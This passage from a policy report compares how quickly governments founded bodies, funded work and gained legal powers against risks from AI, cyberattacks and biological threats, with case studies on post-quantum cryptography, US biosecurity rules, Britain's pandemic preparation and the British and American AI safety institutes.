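| Estonia, foreign minister's statement, May 2007 | National response team, 2006 | Below zero | Emergency Act, July 2009 | 26 months |

Britain appears twice because its first cybersecurity strategy came out in 2009, 16 months before the risk reached the top tier. The 2009 date fits the strict definition better. All three countries set up their first public body years before they had the power to impose requirements on a range of industries.

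### Replacing encryption before it breaks

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret over an open network. RSA, one of the main methods, works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product would take an ordinary computer far too long. A newer family of methods uses elliptic curves. The same techniques produce digital signatures, which prove that a message or software update came from its supposed sender. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could break both RSA and elliptic-curve methods.

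The NSA named the risk that quantum computers pose to cryptography in August 2015, when it announced that it would move to methods that could resist them. In December 2016 the US standards institute, NIST, invited cryptographers worldwide to submit such methods, known as post-quantum cryptography. It received 82 proposals and accepted 69 as complete. It chose four winners in July 2022 and published the first three standards on 13 August 2024, nine years after the NSA's announcement.

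Cryptographers spent most of those years trying to break each other's proposals. Nobody can prove that a method is secure, so the best evidence is that many experts have tried and failed to break it. In February 2022 a researcher at IBM broke Rainbow, one of the finalists, in a weekend on a laptop. That summer two mathematicians broke SIKE, another surviving candidate, in about an hour on a single processor. If NIST had hurried and chosen either one, governments would have installed it and then had to replace it.

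The remaining work falls to everyone who owns a computer system. An organisation has to find everywhere it uses the old methods, including inside equipment that nobody can update. Both ends of a connection need the new software. The new keys and signatures are also much larger. A typical signature grows from 64 bytes to about 3,300, which can be too much for small devices.

Web traffic moved to post-quantum encryption first, because a few companies run the main browsers and many of the servers. By late 2025 more than half of the human web traffic reaching Cloudflare, a large network provider, used it. Digital signatures and older equipment lagged well behind.

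Governments moved less urgently. In 2022 President Biden set 2035 as the target for moving federal systems to quantum-resistant encryption. In 2024 the White House estimated that this would cost civilian agencies $7.1 billion. GAO reported in November 2024 that no single federal body was in charge of the national effort. In 2026 President Trump brought the federal deadline forward to 2030, and Google chose 2029 for its own systems (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

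### The disclosures of 2026

AI became good at breaking codes while this work was under way. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. Neither threatened a system in use. One seriously weakened HAWK, a candidate for a later round of post-quantum signature standards. The other improved on known attacks against a shortened version of AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data once two computers share a key.

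The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", because the world was choosing new algorithms and could still discard weak ones (quoted in Willison, 2026). HAWK supports his view, since a flaw in a candidate does far less harm than a flaw in a standard.

Green's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) also explains why such results are hard to check. Anyone can run a complete attack and see whether it recovers the key, but an attack that only makes code-breaking somewhat faster needs a mathematical proof. Even when a computer verifies the proof, a human expert may have to confirm that it proves the right statement. A government without such experts has to rely on the judgment of a company or another government.

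On 2 December the NSA told the owners of national security systems to speed up their switch to post-quantum cryptography "immediately". According to the text quoted in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the agency revealed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use, and it repeated an older warning that adversaries were already storing encrypted data to decode later. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call that night. American officials said in a separate statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery, and its chief executive recommended a "measured approach" for most users.

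Three days later the two companies, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, gave a few more details in a joint statement. Each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the US government. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies didn't name the algorithms or disclose their methods or the exact dates of discovery. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, Johnson (2026) took the statement as a strong sign that encryption will not suddenly collapse.

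Cloudflare's chief executive, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Anthropic and OpenAI didn't confirm this, and wrote that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public". Without the discovery dates, outsiders can't calculate how long the government took to warn the public. It is also unclear whether the NSA already knew of the flaws. The agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it has a reason to keep some weaknesses secret.

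### What nine years bought

The early start was most valuable because it gave the NSA something to recommend. NIST took 92 months from inviting proposals to publishing standards. At that pace, a competition that opened on the day of the NSA's advisory would finish in August 2034. A government in a panic could choose a replacement much sooner, but it would risk choosing an algorithm that is later broken, as SIKE was.

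The NSA and NIST prepared replacements for the old methods because they expected quantum computers to break them. Ordinary computers and AI models weakened the old methods first, but the replacements were still useful because they rely on different mathematics. To prepare, the agencies only had to accept that the old methods might fail and that changing them would take years, even if they were wrong about the cause.

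The slow adoption left a lot of information exposed. Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician, devised a simple test for whether information is at risk. Let *x* be the number of years that information must stay secret, *y* the years needed to switch to new encryption, and *z* the years until somebody can break the old kind. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some information will be readable while it still matters. Suppose that a federal agency sends files that must stay secret for ten years, and finishes its switch in 2030, four years from now. The last files it sends with the old encryption stay sensitive until 2040, so that encryption has to hold for 14 years. New findings about the old methods make *z* smaller, and the agency can only respond by reducing *y*, which won't protect messages that an adversary has already recorded.

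Purchasing rules moved slowly too. New equipment for American national security systems doesn't have to use post-quantum methods until 1 January 2027, 30 days after the NSA's advisory and more than 11 years after its first warning, so agencies could keep buying vulnerable equipment throughout 2026. Some of it will run for years. Anthropic and OpenAI weren't ready either. Ma (2026) also reported, in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, that they had planned to finish their own switch "several years out" and have now moved the date to the first half of 2027.

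Moving quickly is also risky, because people are using AI to test the replacements too. A few days before the joint statement, Anthropic published a separate result that weakens the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two main post-quantum standards. Otto reported that the method poses no practical danger, but that Anthropic was "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. NIST's third standard relies on older, better-understood mathematics, but it only covers signatures. In 2025 NIST chose a backup for ML-KEM that doesn't use lattices.

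Security specialists therefore advise organisations to build systems that let them change the algorithm without replacing everything around it, an approach called crypto-agility. This costs more at the start, but it would have made the present switch much quicker, since many organisations are still on the first step the NSA asked for, which is to list where they use the old methods.

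## Biosecurity: a history of naming and building

Biosecurity is protection against dangerous organisms, whether they spread naturally, escape from a laboratory or serve as weapons. The United States has handled much of it by attaching conditions to research funding. This can be done without a new law and is often quick, but it leaves out anyone who doesn't take the money. In Britain, pandemic influenza headed the government's list of risks for years, yet the country was badly prepared when Covid-19 arrived.

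### Genetic engineering

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a harmless bacterium might acquire genes that made it dangerous. Scientists at a conference that July voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the journal *Science* published their letter in September. In July 1974 a committee under the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, and asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to appoint an advisory committee. Everyone observed the voluntary pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

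The government set up the advisory committee on 7 October 1974 to evaluate "potential biological and ecological hazards". That is the best date for when it named the risk, because officials then accepted that dealing with it was their job. The committee first met at the end of February 1975, so the founding lag was less than five months.

The meeting coincided with a conference at Asilomar in California, where about 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, worked out which experiments needed which precautions. Only four or five of them voted against the final statement (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). NIH's committee adopted the statement almost at once as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

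Permanent rules took another 16 months. The committee's July 1975 draft drew many letters, most calling it too lax. A new subcommittee rewrote it, and in December the full committee voted item by item on three versions. Donald Fredrickson, by then NIH's director, issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. NIH (1976) announced that they applied from that day to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors. The lag was 21 months from the committee's creation, or 33 months from the scientists' first published letter.

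Few laboratories could do this work, and most of them depended on NIH. Fredrickson also did not need a vote in Congress, because he was issuing "guidelines, not regulations", as he put it in his account for NIH.

The pause probably helped too, because the scientists had stopped their own experiments and needed rules before they could start again, whereas companies facing a new rule often gain from delay. Fredrickson was in a hurry for the same reason. He issued the guidelines before finishing the environmental impact statement, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. NIH completed that statement in October 1977, so waiting for it would have delayed the guidelines by 16 months.

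At first, the guidelines were binding only on NIH-supported research (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Congress debated bills to cover everyone but passed none. In August 1978, Britain used its existing workplace safety law to regulate the same kind of research, including in private laboratories.

The quick agreement among scientists also left other people out. Fredrickson describes about five years of angry hearings, draft bills and attempts to stop the research in court. One French participant complained that Asilomar had included no ecologists with a global point of view.

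None of the feared hazards had appeared when Fredrickson was writing, 15 years after the conference. He argues against judging the conference on that basis, because the participants couldn't have known. NIH could relax its rules without legislation, and it started doing so at the end of 1978. This fits Collingridge's preference for decisions that are easy to correct.

### Dangerous pathogens

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio laboratory worker with links to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, bought plague bacteria by mail from a national collection of microbes. Prosecutors charged him with fraud for lying in his order. Federal law at the time banned private citizens from owning plague bacteria only if they meant to use them as a weapon.

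Congress responded in the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 24 April 1996, most of which concerned other kinds of terrorism and criminal appeals. Congress wrote in the act that terrorists could use certain organisms as weapons and that the government should regulate both their transfer and possession, but it ordered rules only for transfers. From 15 April 1997, laboratories that shipped or received a listed organism had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The legal-powers lag was 12 months from the act, or 23 from Harris's purchase.

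In 2001, a laboratory that already had anthrax and never shipped it didn't have to tell anyone. That September and October, somebody mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. Investigators had no national list of the laboratories that held the bacterium. Congress required such a list in June 2002, and the rule took effect in February 2003, 81 months after Congress first wrote that the government should regulate possession.

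Medicines took longer. President Clinton made defence against biological terrorism a priority in a directive of 21 June 1995, and in 1999 the government began a national stockpile of drugs and vaccines. But companies had little reason to develop new treatments for anthrax or smallpox because the government was the only likely buyer. The Project BioShield Act, which President Bush signed on 21 July 2004, set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy such products.

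The money was hard to use because the government generally paid on delivery, so companies had to finance years of trials themselves. The largest early contract, worth $877 million, went to VaxGen, a small firm, for a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen missed its deadlines, and the government cancelled the contract in December 2006. That month Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which could pay for development as well as finished products.

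The government created BARDA 138 months after Clinton's directive and 63 months after the first anthrax letters. Measuring the funding lag to BioShield instead would shorten it by 29 months, but the agency that could spend the money well didn't exist yet. BARDA later helped pay for Covid-19 vaccines, so capacity built against one danger was also useful against another.

The FBI concluded in 2008 that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at the army's biodefence laboratory, had sent the letters. He had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, a register of laboratories would have narrowed the search but wouldn't have stopped him. The spending after 2001 gave more people access to dangerous organisms. GAO reported in 2009 that high-containment laboratories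 had multiplied and that no agency was responsible for judging how many the country needed.

### Research that could be misused

Some legitimate research could help someone make a weapon. In 2001 Australian scientists reported that adding a gene to mousepox, a relative of smallpox, let the virus kill vaccinated mice. In October 2003 a National Academies committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink published a report that listed seven kinds of experiment needing review and called for a national advisory board. The US government adopted the committee's concern, and so named the risk, when its health department announced the board on 4 March 2004.

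The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity first met 16 months later, on 30 June 2005, and proposed a system of oversight in June 2007. The government did not adopt one for almost five years. In late 2011, news spread that laboratories in the Netherlands and Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it passed between ferrets through the air. On 29 March 2012, the government told its agencies to review the research they funded on 15 pathogens and toxins for seven kinds of experiment much like those on Fink's list.

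The policy came 97 months after the government named the risk. The timing fits Kingdon's theory, since the board's proposal had been ready since 2007. An alarming experiment was enough to prompt action without an outbreak.

In 2014 federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on NIH's campus. On 17 October the White House paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause lasted 38 months, until the health department adopted a framework in December 2017 for reviewing such projects one by one. The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA experiments lasted seven months. It interrupted a whole field whose leaders were keen to resume, while the 2014 pause affected few projects, so fewer people pressed for a decision.

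In May 2024 the Biden administration combined the separate policies on misuse and on enhanced pathogens into one, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. Universities and other institutions had already prepared to implement it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In the order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), Trump accused his predecessor of allowing dangerous research with too little oversight.

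Officials had 120 days to produce a replacement policy and took 441. The White House approved it on 20 July 2026 and released it on 28 July (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a biological agent more dangerous, and for certain research abroad. Everyone involved, from the scientist to the funding agency, must attest that a project is outside the banned categories. ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, says in its summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that an independent body will also review projects.

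Earlier policies relied on lists of pathogens, while under the White House's new policy on high-risk life sciences, reviewers assess how much damage the research could do. This covers organisms nobody thought to list but gives reviewers more to argue about. *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (Nextgov, 2026) reported that the policy calls for monitoring the dangers of AI but doesn't ban its use in hazardous projects.

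The ban is still a condition on federal funding, 22 years after the government named the risk. A privately funded laboratory can do the same experiment if it follows the separate rules on listed pathogens. The next president can also easily change such a condition, as the 2024 policy showed.

### Orders for synthetic DNA

Companies make DNA to order from a sequence that a customer sends them. Some began checking orders before the government asked them to. In 2009 leading firms formed a consortium and agreed to screen both sequences and customers, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. On 13 October 2010 the health department named the risk in voluntary guidance, which asked firms to look out for sequences from dangerous organisms and for suspicious buyers.

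Voluntary screening of DNA synthesis orders has the same weakness as AI companies' promises, because a firm that stays out saves money. Someone with bad intentions would choose that firm, so screening can cover most of the market and still miss the most dangerous orders.

The government first put pressure on buyers through President Biden's AI order of October 2023. Under that order, the White House science office (OSTP) issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on 29 April 2024, 163 months after the first guidance. The framework would require anyone with federal money for life-science research to buy DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from suppliers that screened their orders. Biosecurity specialists had wanted such a rule for years, and the AI order created the opportunity for it.

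Trump's order of May 2025 told officials to revise or replace the 2024 framework for nucleic acid synthesis screening. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) concludes that this left the path forward uncertain. On its web page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, ASPR said after the order only that an update would come once a new framework was available.

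The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the order's call for legislative proposals on research without federal funding, but wanted Congress to give clearer authority to regulate DNA synthesis (*Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, 2025). In June 2026, researchers, security specialists and former White House officials were still asking for mandatory screening in an open letter (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). By then the legal-powers lag had run for at least 187 months. Existing rules on listed pathogens cover some synthetic DNA, such as the full genomes of certain viruses, so the gap is mostly in shorter pieces and unlisted organisms.

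| Risk in the United States | Government named it | First rule | Lag | Who had to follow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic engineering | October 1974 | NIH guidelines, June 1976 | 21 months | NIH laboratories, grantees and contractors |
| Transfer of dangerous pathogens | April 1996 | CDC rule, April 1997 | 12 months | Laboratories that shipped or received them |
| Possession of dangerous pathogens | April 1996 | Registration rule, February 2003 | 81 months | Laboratories that held them |
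| Misuse of research | March 2004 | Review policy, March 2012 | 97 months | Federal agencies and researchers they funded |
| Misuse of DNA orders | October 2010 | Purchasing framework, April 2024 | 163 months | Researchers with federal life-science funding |

The government sometimes took years to set conditions on funding. NIH took 21 months in the 1970s, when the affected scientists wanted rules, but the policy on misuse took 8 years and the policy on DNA orders took more than 13. Only the rules on handling pathogens applied to people who took no federal money, and Congress passed both laws behind them after an alarming case.

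### Britain and the wrong pandemic

The British government published its first National Risk Register in August 2008. The register ranked pandemic influenza as the threat with the greatest potential impact, well above terrorist attacks and coastal flooding, according to CIDRAP News' *Britain ranks flu pandemic among top threats* (2008). Officials estimated that a pandemic might infect up to half the population and cause 50,000 to 750,000 extra deaths, according to the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register* (2008). Influenza had topped the government's confidential assessments since 2005, so measuring the lag from the register's publication makes it about three years too short.

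By then the British government had enough of the antiviral drug Tamiflu to treat a quarter of the population, and contracts that would let it buy vaccine for everyone once manufacturers could make it. For influenza drugs, the funding lag would be negative if measured from the register.

Swine flu arrived in 2009 and was mild for most people. In a 2010 review, Deirdre Hine praised the response but warned that a more severe pandemic would probably have overwhelmed public health staff sooner. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register* (2010) kept pandemic disease as the highest risk. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), concludes that swine flu gave governments a false sense of security. A focusing event that turns out to be mild can therefore slow preparation.

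Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the Inquiry, found that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Officials planned around a single severe scenario for influenza and a much smaller one for any other new disease, which they based on the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003:

| Year of assessment | Influenza pandemic, worst-case deaths | Other new disease, worst-case deaths |
|---|---|---|
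| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain, about a thousand times as many as in the 2019 scenario for a new disease other than influenza. No scenario covered a new disease that could spread like influenza but for which Britain had no stockpiled drug.

The influenza scenario also assumed that the virus would spread unchecked. Planners therefore concentrated on treating the sick and managing deaths, and had little reason to build mass testing or contact tracing. Public Health England, the agency responsible for testing, used "large scale" to mean a few hundred cases.

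### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of the seventh week of an influenza pandemic. They represented 13 government departments, the health service and other bodies, but only 8 of the 42 local emergency partnerships. The report on the exercise listed 22 detailed lessons, including some about shortages of capacity in hospitals and social care. It concluded that Britain's plans and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic.

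A committee of ministers discussed the subject in February 2017. Theresa May, then prime minister, said that pandemic influenza was the greatest risk the country faced, but nobody at the meeting referred to the report's main conclusion. The ministers asked officials to consider more radical ways of slowing transmission, such as keeping non-essential workers at home, but officials left these measures out of the plan they wrote in April.

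A Pandemic Flu Readiness Board started in March 2017, five months after the exercise, with a deadline of early 2018. By August a senior official was warning that the health department had committed too few people to it. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, and the committee of ministers above it never met again. In June 2020, during the pandemic, work on 14 of the 22 lessons was still unfinished.

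Matt Hancock, health secretary from 2018, told the Inquiry that he had found the board's existence reassuring. The founding lag is misleading for the same reason. It would be about five months, measured from Cygnus to the board's opening, which looks like a good result, but the board then went a year without meeting.

The board had finished some of its work, including a draft emergency bill. Much of the rest stopped because officials were busy with Operation Yellowhammer, the plan for leaving the European Union without a deal. Some ministers argued that Yellowhammer helped in the end, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff and learned more about supply chains. Hallett points out that the board was already behind schedule and concludes that it wouldn't have finished on time even without Yellowhammer.

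Other work understandably kept taking priority over pandemic preparation. A possible no-deal Brexit had a date, whereas officials told Hancock that a pandemic had about a 3% chance of starting in any given year. A minister who postponed preparations for a year would therefore see no pandemic start in that year 97% of the time, although the chance of one starting within ten years was about 26%.

Hallett also blames staff turnover, secrecy and a habit of producing documents instead of equipment and trained people. A smaller exercise in February 2016 had simulated an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus, and produced 12 actions. Nobody was made responsible for them, and the body representing English councils didn't learn of the exercise until 2022. One unfinished action was a briefing on how South Korea had handled MERS in 2015. South Korea used that experience to build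 a laboratory network that could expand testing quickly, and it detected and isolated Covid-19 cases early in 2020.

The Inquiry had the advantage of hindsight, and its critics can fairly say that every country looks unprepared after a disaster. Experts across the West had ranked influenza as the greatest threat, and Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning team, said she didn't have enough staff to plan for many scenarios. Those points help to explain why Britain focused on influenza, but they don't excuse its failure to finish acting on the lessons of Cygnus, which was an exercise for an influenza pandemic.

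Hallett recommended a national exercise at least every three years, with reports published within three months and action plans within six. The government held Exercise Pegasus, its largest pandemic exercise so far, in autumn 2025. Ministers said in their response to the Inquiry that it had also established a single cabinet committee for resilience. In 2026, about six years after Covid-19 reached Britain, the government replaced its 2011 influenza strategy with the *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which covers pandemics more generally. In the accompanying announcement, *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*, it promised larger stocks of testing chemicals and equipment. Ministers have since also promised money for the AI Biosecurity Lab.

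### What a risk register can do

The register helped officials compare different kinds of danger, and probably helped justify the influenza stockpiles. But it didn't give anyone a budget or a deadline, and a risk could stay at the top for years while work on it stalled. Northern Ireland's health department warned in its own register for 2018–19 that poor planning might leave it unable to respond to an emergency. The department did too little about this before the pandemic, and told the Inquiry it lacked the resources.

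Registers can also be falsely reassuring. From 2008 to 2019, the government claimed in its risk assessments that the health department had a contingency plan for SARS. Hallett asked for it but received only interim documents from public health agencies, and she doubts that a national plan ever existed. Outsiders could have discovered this earlier if the government had published its plans alongside its risks, except where secrecy was necessary.

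The wording of a risk register matters as much as its ranking of risks, because officials prepare for the scenario they write down. Britain listed influenza as a possible pandemic but other new diseases only as local outbreaks, so it had not named a danger like Covid-19. The 2023 register's brief entry on AI, which gave misinformation as an example, was limited in the same way. A measure of the lag should therefore count a register entry as naming only the danger it describes, at the scale it describes.

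## Which conditions went with a shorter lag

The table lists the AI cases alongside those from cybersecurity and biosecurity. Lags are in months from the day the government named the risk, and "at least" marks a lag that had not ended by early December 2026. A dash means the government set no target or the case has no clear end.

| Case | Risk named | Founding lag | Funding lag | Legal-powers lag |
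|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI: Britain, loss of control | September 2021 | 25 | At most 48 | At least 62 |
| AI: United States, frontier models | October 2023 | 3 | At least 37 | 3, but lost a year later |
| AI: European Union, loss of control | November 2023 | 4 | Still open in 2025 | 33 |
| AI: European Union, discrimination | February 2020 | 48 | – | At least 81 |
| Cyber: Britain | June 2009 | Under 12 | 21 | 107 |
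| Cyber: United States, vital industries | July 1996 | 19 | – | At least 364 |
| Cyber: Estonia | May 2007 | Below zero | – | 26 |
| Bio: United States, genetic engineering | October 1974 | Under 5 | – | 21, funded research only |
| Bio: United States, drugs against bioterrorism | June 1995 | 138 | 109 | – |
| Bio: United States, possession of pathogens | April 1996 | No new body | – | 81 |
| Bio: United States, misuse of research | March 2004 | 16 | – | 97, funded research only |
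| Bio: United States, DNA orders | October 2010 | No new body | – | At least 193 |
| Bio: Britain, pandemic influenza | August 2008 | 103 | Below zero, for drugs | – |

In eight of the nine rows with both figures, the legal power took longer than the public body, usually several times as long. The exception is the American power over AI developers, which came at about the same time as the institute. The median lag before a body was founded is 16 months. Four of the eleven lags for legal powers have not ended, but the median of all eleven will be between 81 and 97 months however those four turn out. The funding column is mostly empty because governments seldom say how much money and staff a risk needs.

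Thirteen cases are too few for statistical analysis. Nine conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 512 ways, so almost every combination is missing from the table. Seven of the cases are American and three are British. All of them also have a written history. A risk that a ministry named once and then forgot leaves little to study, so lags in general are probably longer than the ones in the table.

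Many of the dates are open to argument. Britain's founding lag for cyber is either under 12 months or 72 months, depending on which strategy and which body one counts. The 103-month lag for influenza ends with a readiness board, although health agencies had worked on the disease throughout. A rule for NIH's grantees and a rule for every power company in a country both end a legal-powers lag, though the first is a much smaller achievement. Pairs of similar cases are easier to interpret than the whole column.

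### Britain on cyberattacks and Britain on AI

Britain was quicker to build capacity against cyberattacks than against loss of control over AI, though the civil service, parliament and spending rules were the same for both. The intelligence agencies already employed people who understood cyberattacks, whereas in June 2023 the science department had one full-time researcher with experience of frontier AI.

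Britain has not yet taken longer to create legal powers on AI than it did on cyberattacks. At the same pace, it would gain a power over AI models in August 2030. It may take longer, because Britain had to meet an EU deadline for the cyber regulations and has since left the EU.

Work on the two risks began fourteen years apart, and much else changed in that time. The King's Speech of July 2024 gives a closer comparison, since the same ministers promised a cyber bill and AI legislation on the same day. The cyber bill reached the Commons 16 months later and was near the end of its passage by December 2026, but ministers still haven't published an AI bill. Both bills had the same sponsors, so support at the top can't explain the difference. The cyber bill could amend existing regulations, while the AI bill had to start from scratch. The AI bill's scope also grew to include copyright, which brought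 in more objectors. Ministers may also have worried more about offending American AI companies than British water companies.

### Britain and the United States on AI

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes within a day of each other in 2023, to address the same risks. Britain's has since grown to several times the size of the American one, even though, as ABC News points out, Britain is far less known for frontier technology.

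The institutes also differ in how much their governments listen to them. In 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reports that the American centre was peripheral to these decisions. Its staff seem to have tested the Anthropic model only days before it went offline. The Commerce Department formally made that decision after a struggle among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, the Treasury secretary and the former AI adviser David Sacks. In Britain, Jade Leung advised the prime minister on AI while she was AISI's chief technology officer, so test results could reach the prime minister through her.

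The main British parties mostly agreed that AI safety was a proper job for government, while American politicians disagreed about it. Britain has had three prime ministers from two parties since AISI opened, and each kept it running and funded. The American centre lost the executive order that had set much of its work after one change of president. Both countries changed government, so that doesn't account for the difference.

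The comparison may be unfair to the United States, where other agencies can also examine models. The White House asked companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their reviews, so those agencies must have been reviewing models. The centre's budget of $10 million a year therefore understates American capacity by an unknown amount. Britain also has no leading AI company of its own to protect, which makes it politically easier to fund a tester well.

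### Disasters and sponsors

After the Colonial Pipeline shutdown of May 2021, the Transportation Security Administration issued an order to pipeline companies within three weeks because it already had emergency powers. The reporting rule for all critical industries, however, was still unfinished 67 months after the shutdown. DARPA also responded quickly after the Morris worm of 1988, when two officials could make the decision.

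A short lag doesn't require a disaster. Britain opened its AI Safety Institute before any AI disaster, and NIH wrote its rules on genetic engineering before anyone had been harmed. The mild swine flu of 2009 probably slowed work on pandemics by reassuring ministers.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, an American research group, told Transformer that he expects American AI policy to have long lulls and short bursts of lawmaking, perhaps after "somebody gets spooked" or people get hurt. This resembles Baumgartner and Jones's account of policymaking generally. If he is right, how much a burst achieves will depend heavily on the powers and proposals officials have ready when it starts.

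A sponsor at the top of government is the condition with the clearest British example of success. AISI opened six months after ministers announced the taskforce, and Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched it himself. But a sponsor shortens the lag only while he or she stays interested and wants the body to do its job. Theresa May told ministers in 2017 that pandemic influenza was the greatest risk the country faced, yet the board working on it later went a year without meeting, after her government had turned its attention to Brexit. The American centre has had plenty of attention from the White House in 2026, but much of it has been unwelcome.

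### Hosts, statutes, staff and money

Every new body in the table, from the FBI's infrastructure centre to the European AI Office, started inside an existing one, so having a host can't explain why some were built faster than others. The hosts differed in how much expertise they already had. GCHQ had cyber experts, while the US health department had few people who could develop a drug, which is part of why its development agency took 138 months.

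A host department's other duties can hinder an AI centre's work. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have discussed moving the American centre from the Commerce Department to the Energy, State or War departments, because Commerce's mission of promoting growth could conflict with safety.

Governments can avoid a long wait for legislation by creating a body without a statute, as they did with AISI, the American centre and the 1988 response team. Yet the US policy on research that could help make weapons took 97 months, even though it never needed a vote in Congress. For almost five of those years, officials had a proposal from their own advisers and did not act on it. Some statutes also brought quick action. Congress ordered rules on shipping dangerous pathogens in April 1996, and laboratories had to follow them 12 months later.

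The evidence for special hiring rules is stronger. AISI recruited dozens of specialists at special rates of pay while about half of the civil service's advertised digital and data jobs went unfilled. But recruitment rules can't protect people once they are hired. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, headed the American centre for four days before the White House removed him.

British ministers seem convinced by AISI's methods. They have set up an AI Economics Institute to study AI's effects on productivity, jobs and growth. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* describes AISI as the model for the new institute, which absorbed the science department's Future of Work Unit and combines civil servants with outside researchers and economists.

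Multi-year funding helped Britain's cyber work, which had £650 million over four years, and AISI, which had a conditional promise of steady funding until the end of the decade. Funding like this lets a laboratory plan equipment and careers. The American centre has a yearly allocation and half of a two-year loan. Long-term money is useful to a body that can spend it as the work goes along. Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for drugs against biological weapons, but the government struggled to spend it because it generally paid only on delivery.

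### Deadlines, owners and willing companies

Legal deadlines worked when the institution responsible could meet them alone, but had much less effect when it had to wait for others and nobody was penalized for being late. The EU's AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both the Commission's powers over general-purpose models and most of the Act's rules on high-risk systems. The powers began on time, but the EU postponed the high-risk rules by at least 16 months because standards bodies and national authorities hadn't finished the work the rules depended on. In the United States, the cyber agency CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for its reporting rule and still hadn't finished the rule 14 months later.

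Naming an owner for each risk takes little effort, and not having one can have serious consequences. Nobody was responsible for the 12 actions from Britain's 2016 coronavirus exercise, and officials left at least one unfinished. But Northern Ireland's health department owned its pandemic risk, recorded it in its register and still did too little.

Britain has only partly settled which department is responsible for AI risks. When AI first entered the National Risk Register in 2023, Tech Monitor reported that critics accused ministers of not knowing how to respond. The science department now keeps a separate AI risk register that includes loss-of-control scenarios, according to a minister's answer from February 2026 on Parallel Parliament. In July ministers announced that responsibility for AISI would move out of that department. Unless the register moved too, the department that lists these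 risks is no longer responsible for the people who test for them.

Cooperation from companies let AISI start testing in the month it opened. The United States had early access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI two years before the EU could demand it. But cooperation may delay legal powers. Britain has had the closest cooperation of the three and has no legal powers, perhaps because a minister with a working arrangement has less reason to fight for a bill.

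Biologists in the 1970s cooperated fully and had rules within 21 months. Their pause on experiments gave them a reason to want rules. AI companies have no such reason, but they would if they needed a licence to sell a model, which is one reason they resist licences.

### What speed cost

Bodies that open quickly without a law are easy to change. Between April and October 2026, the American centre lost two directors, stopped publishing its assessments and was renamed, none of which required a vote in Congress. In the same period, Reuters relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. In May, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department also deleted, without explanation, a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft.

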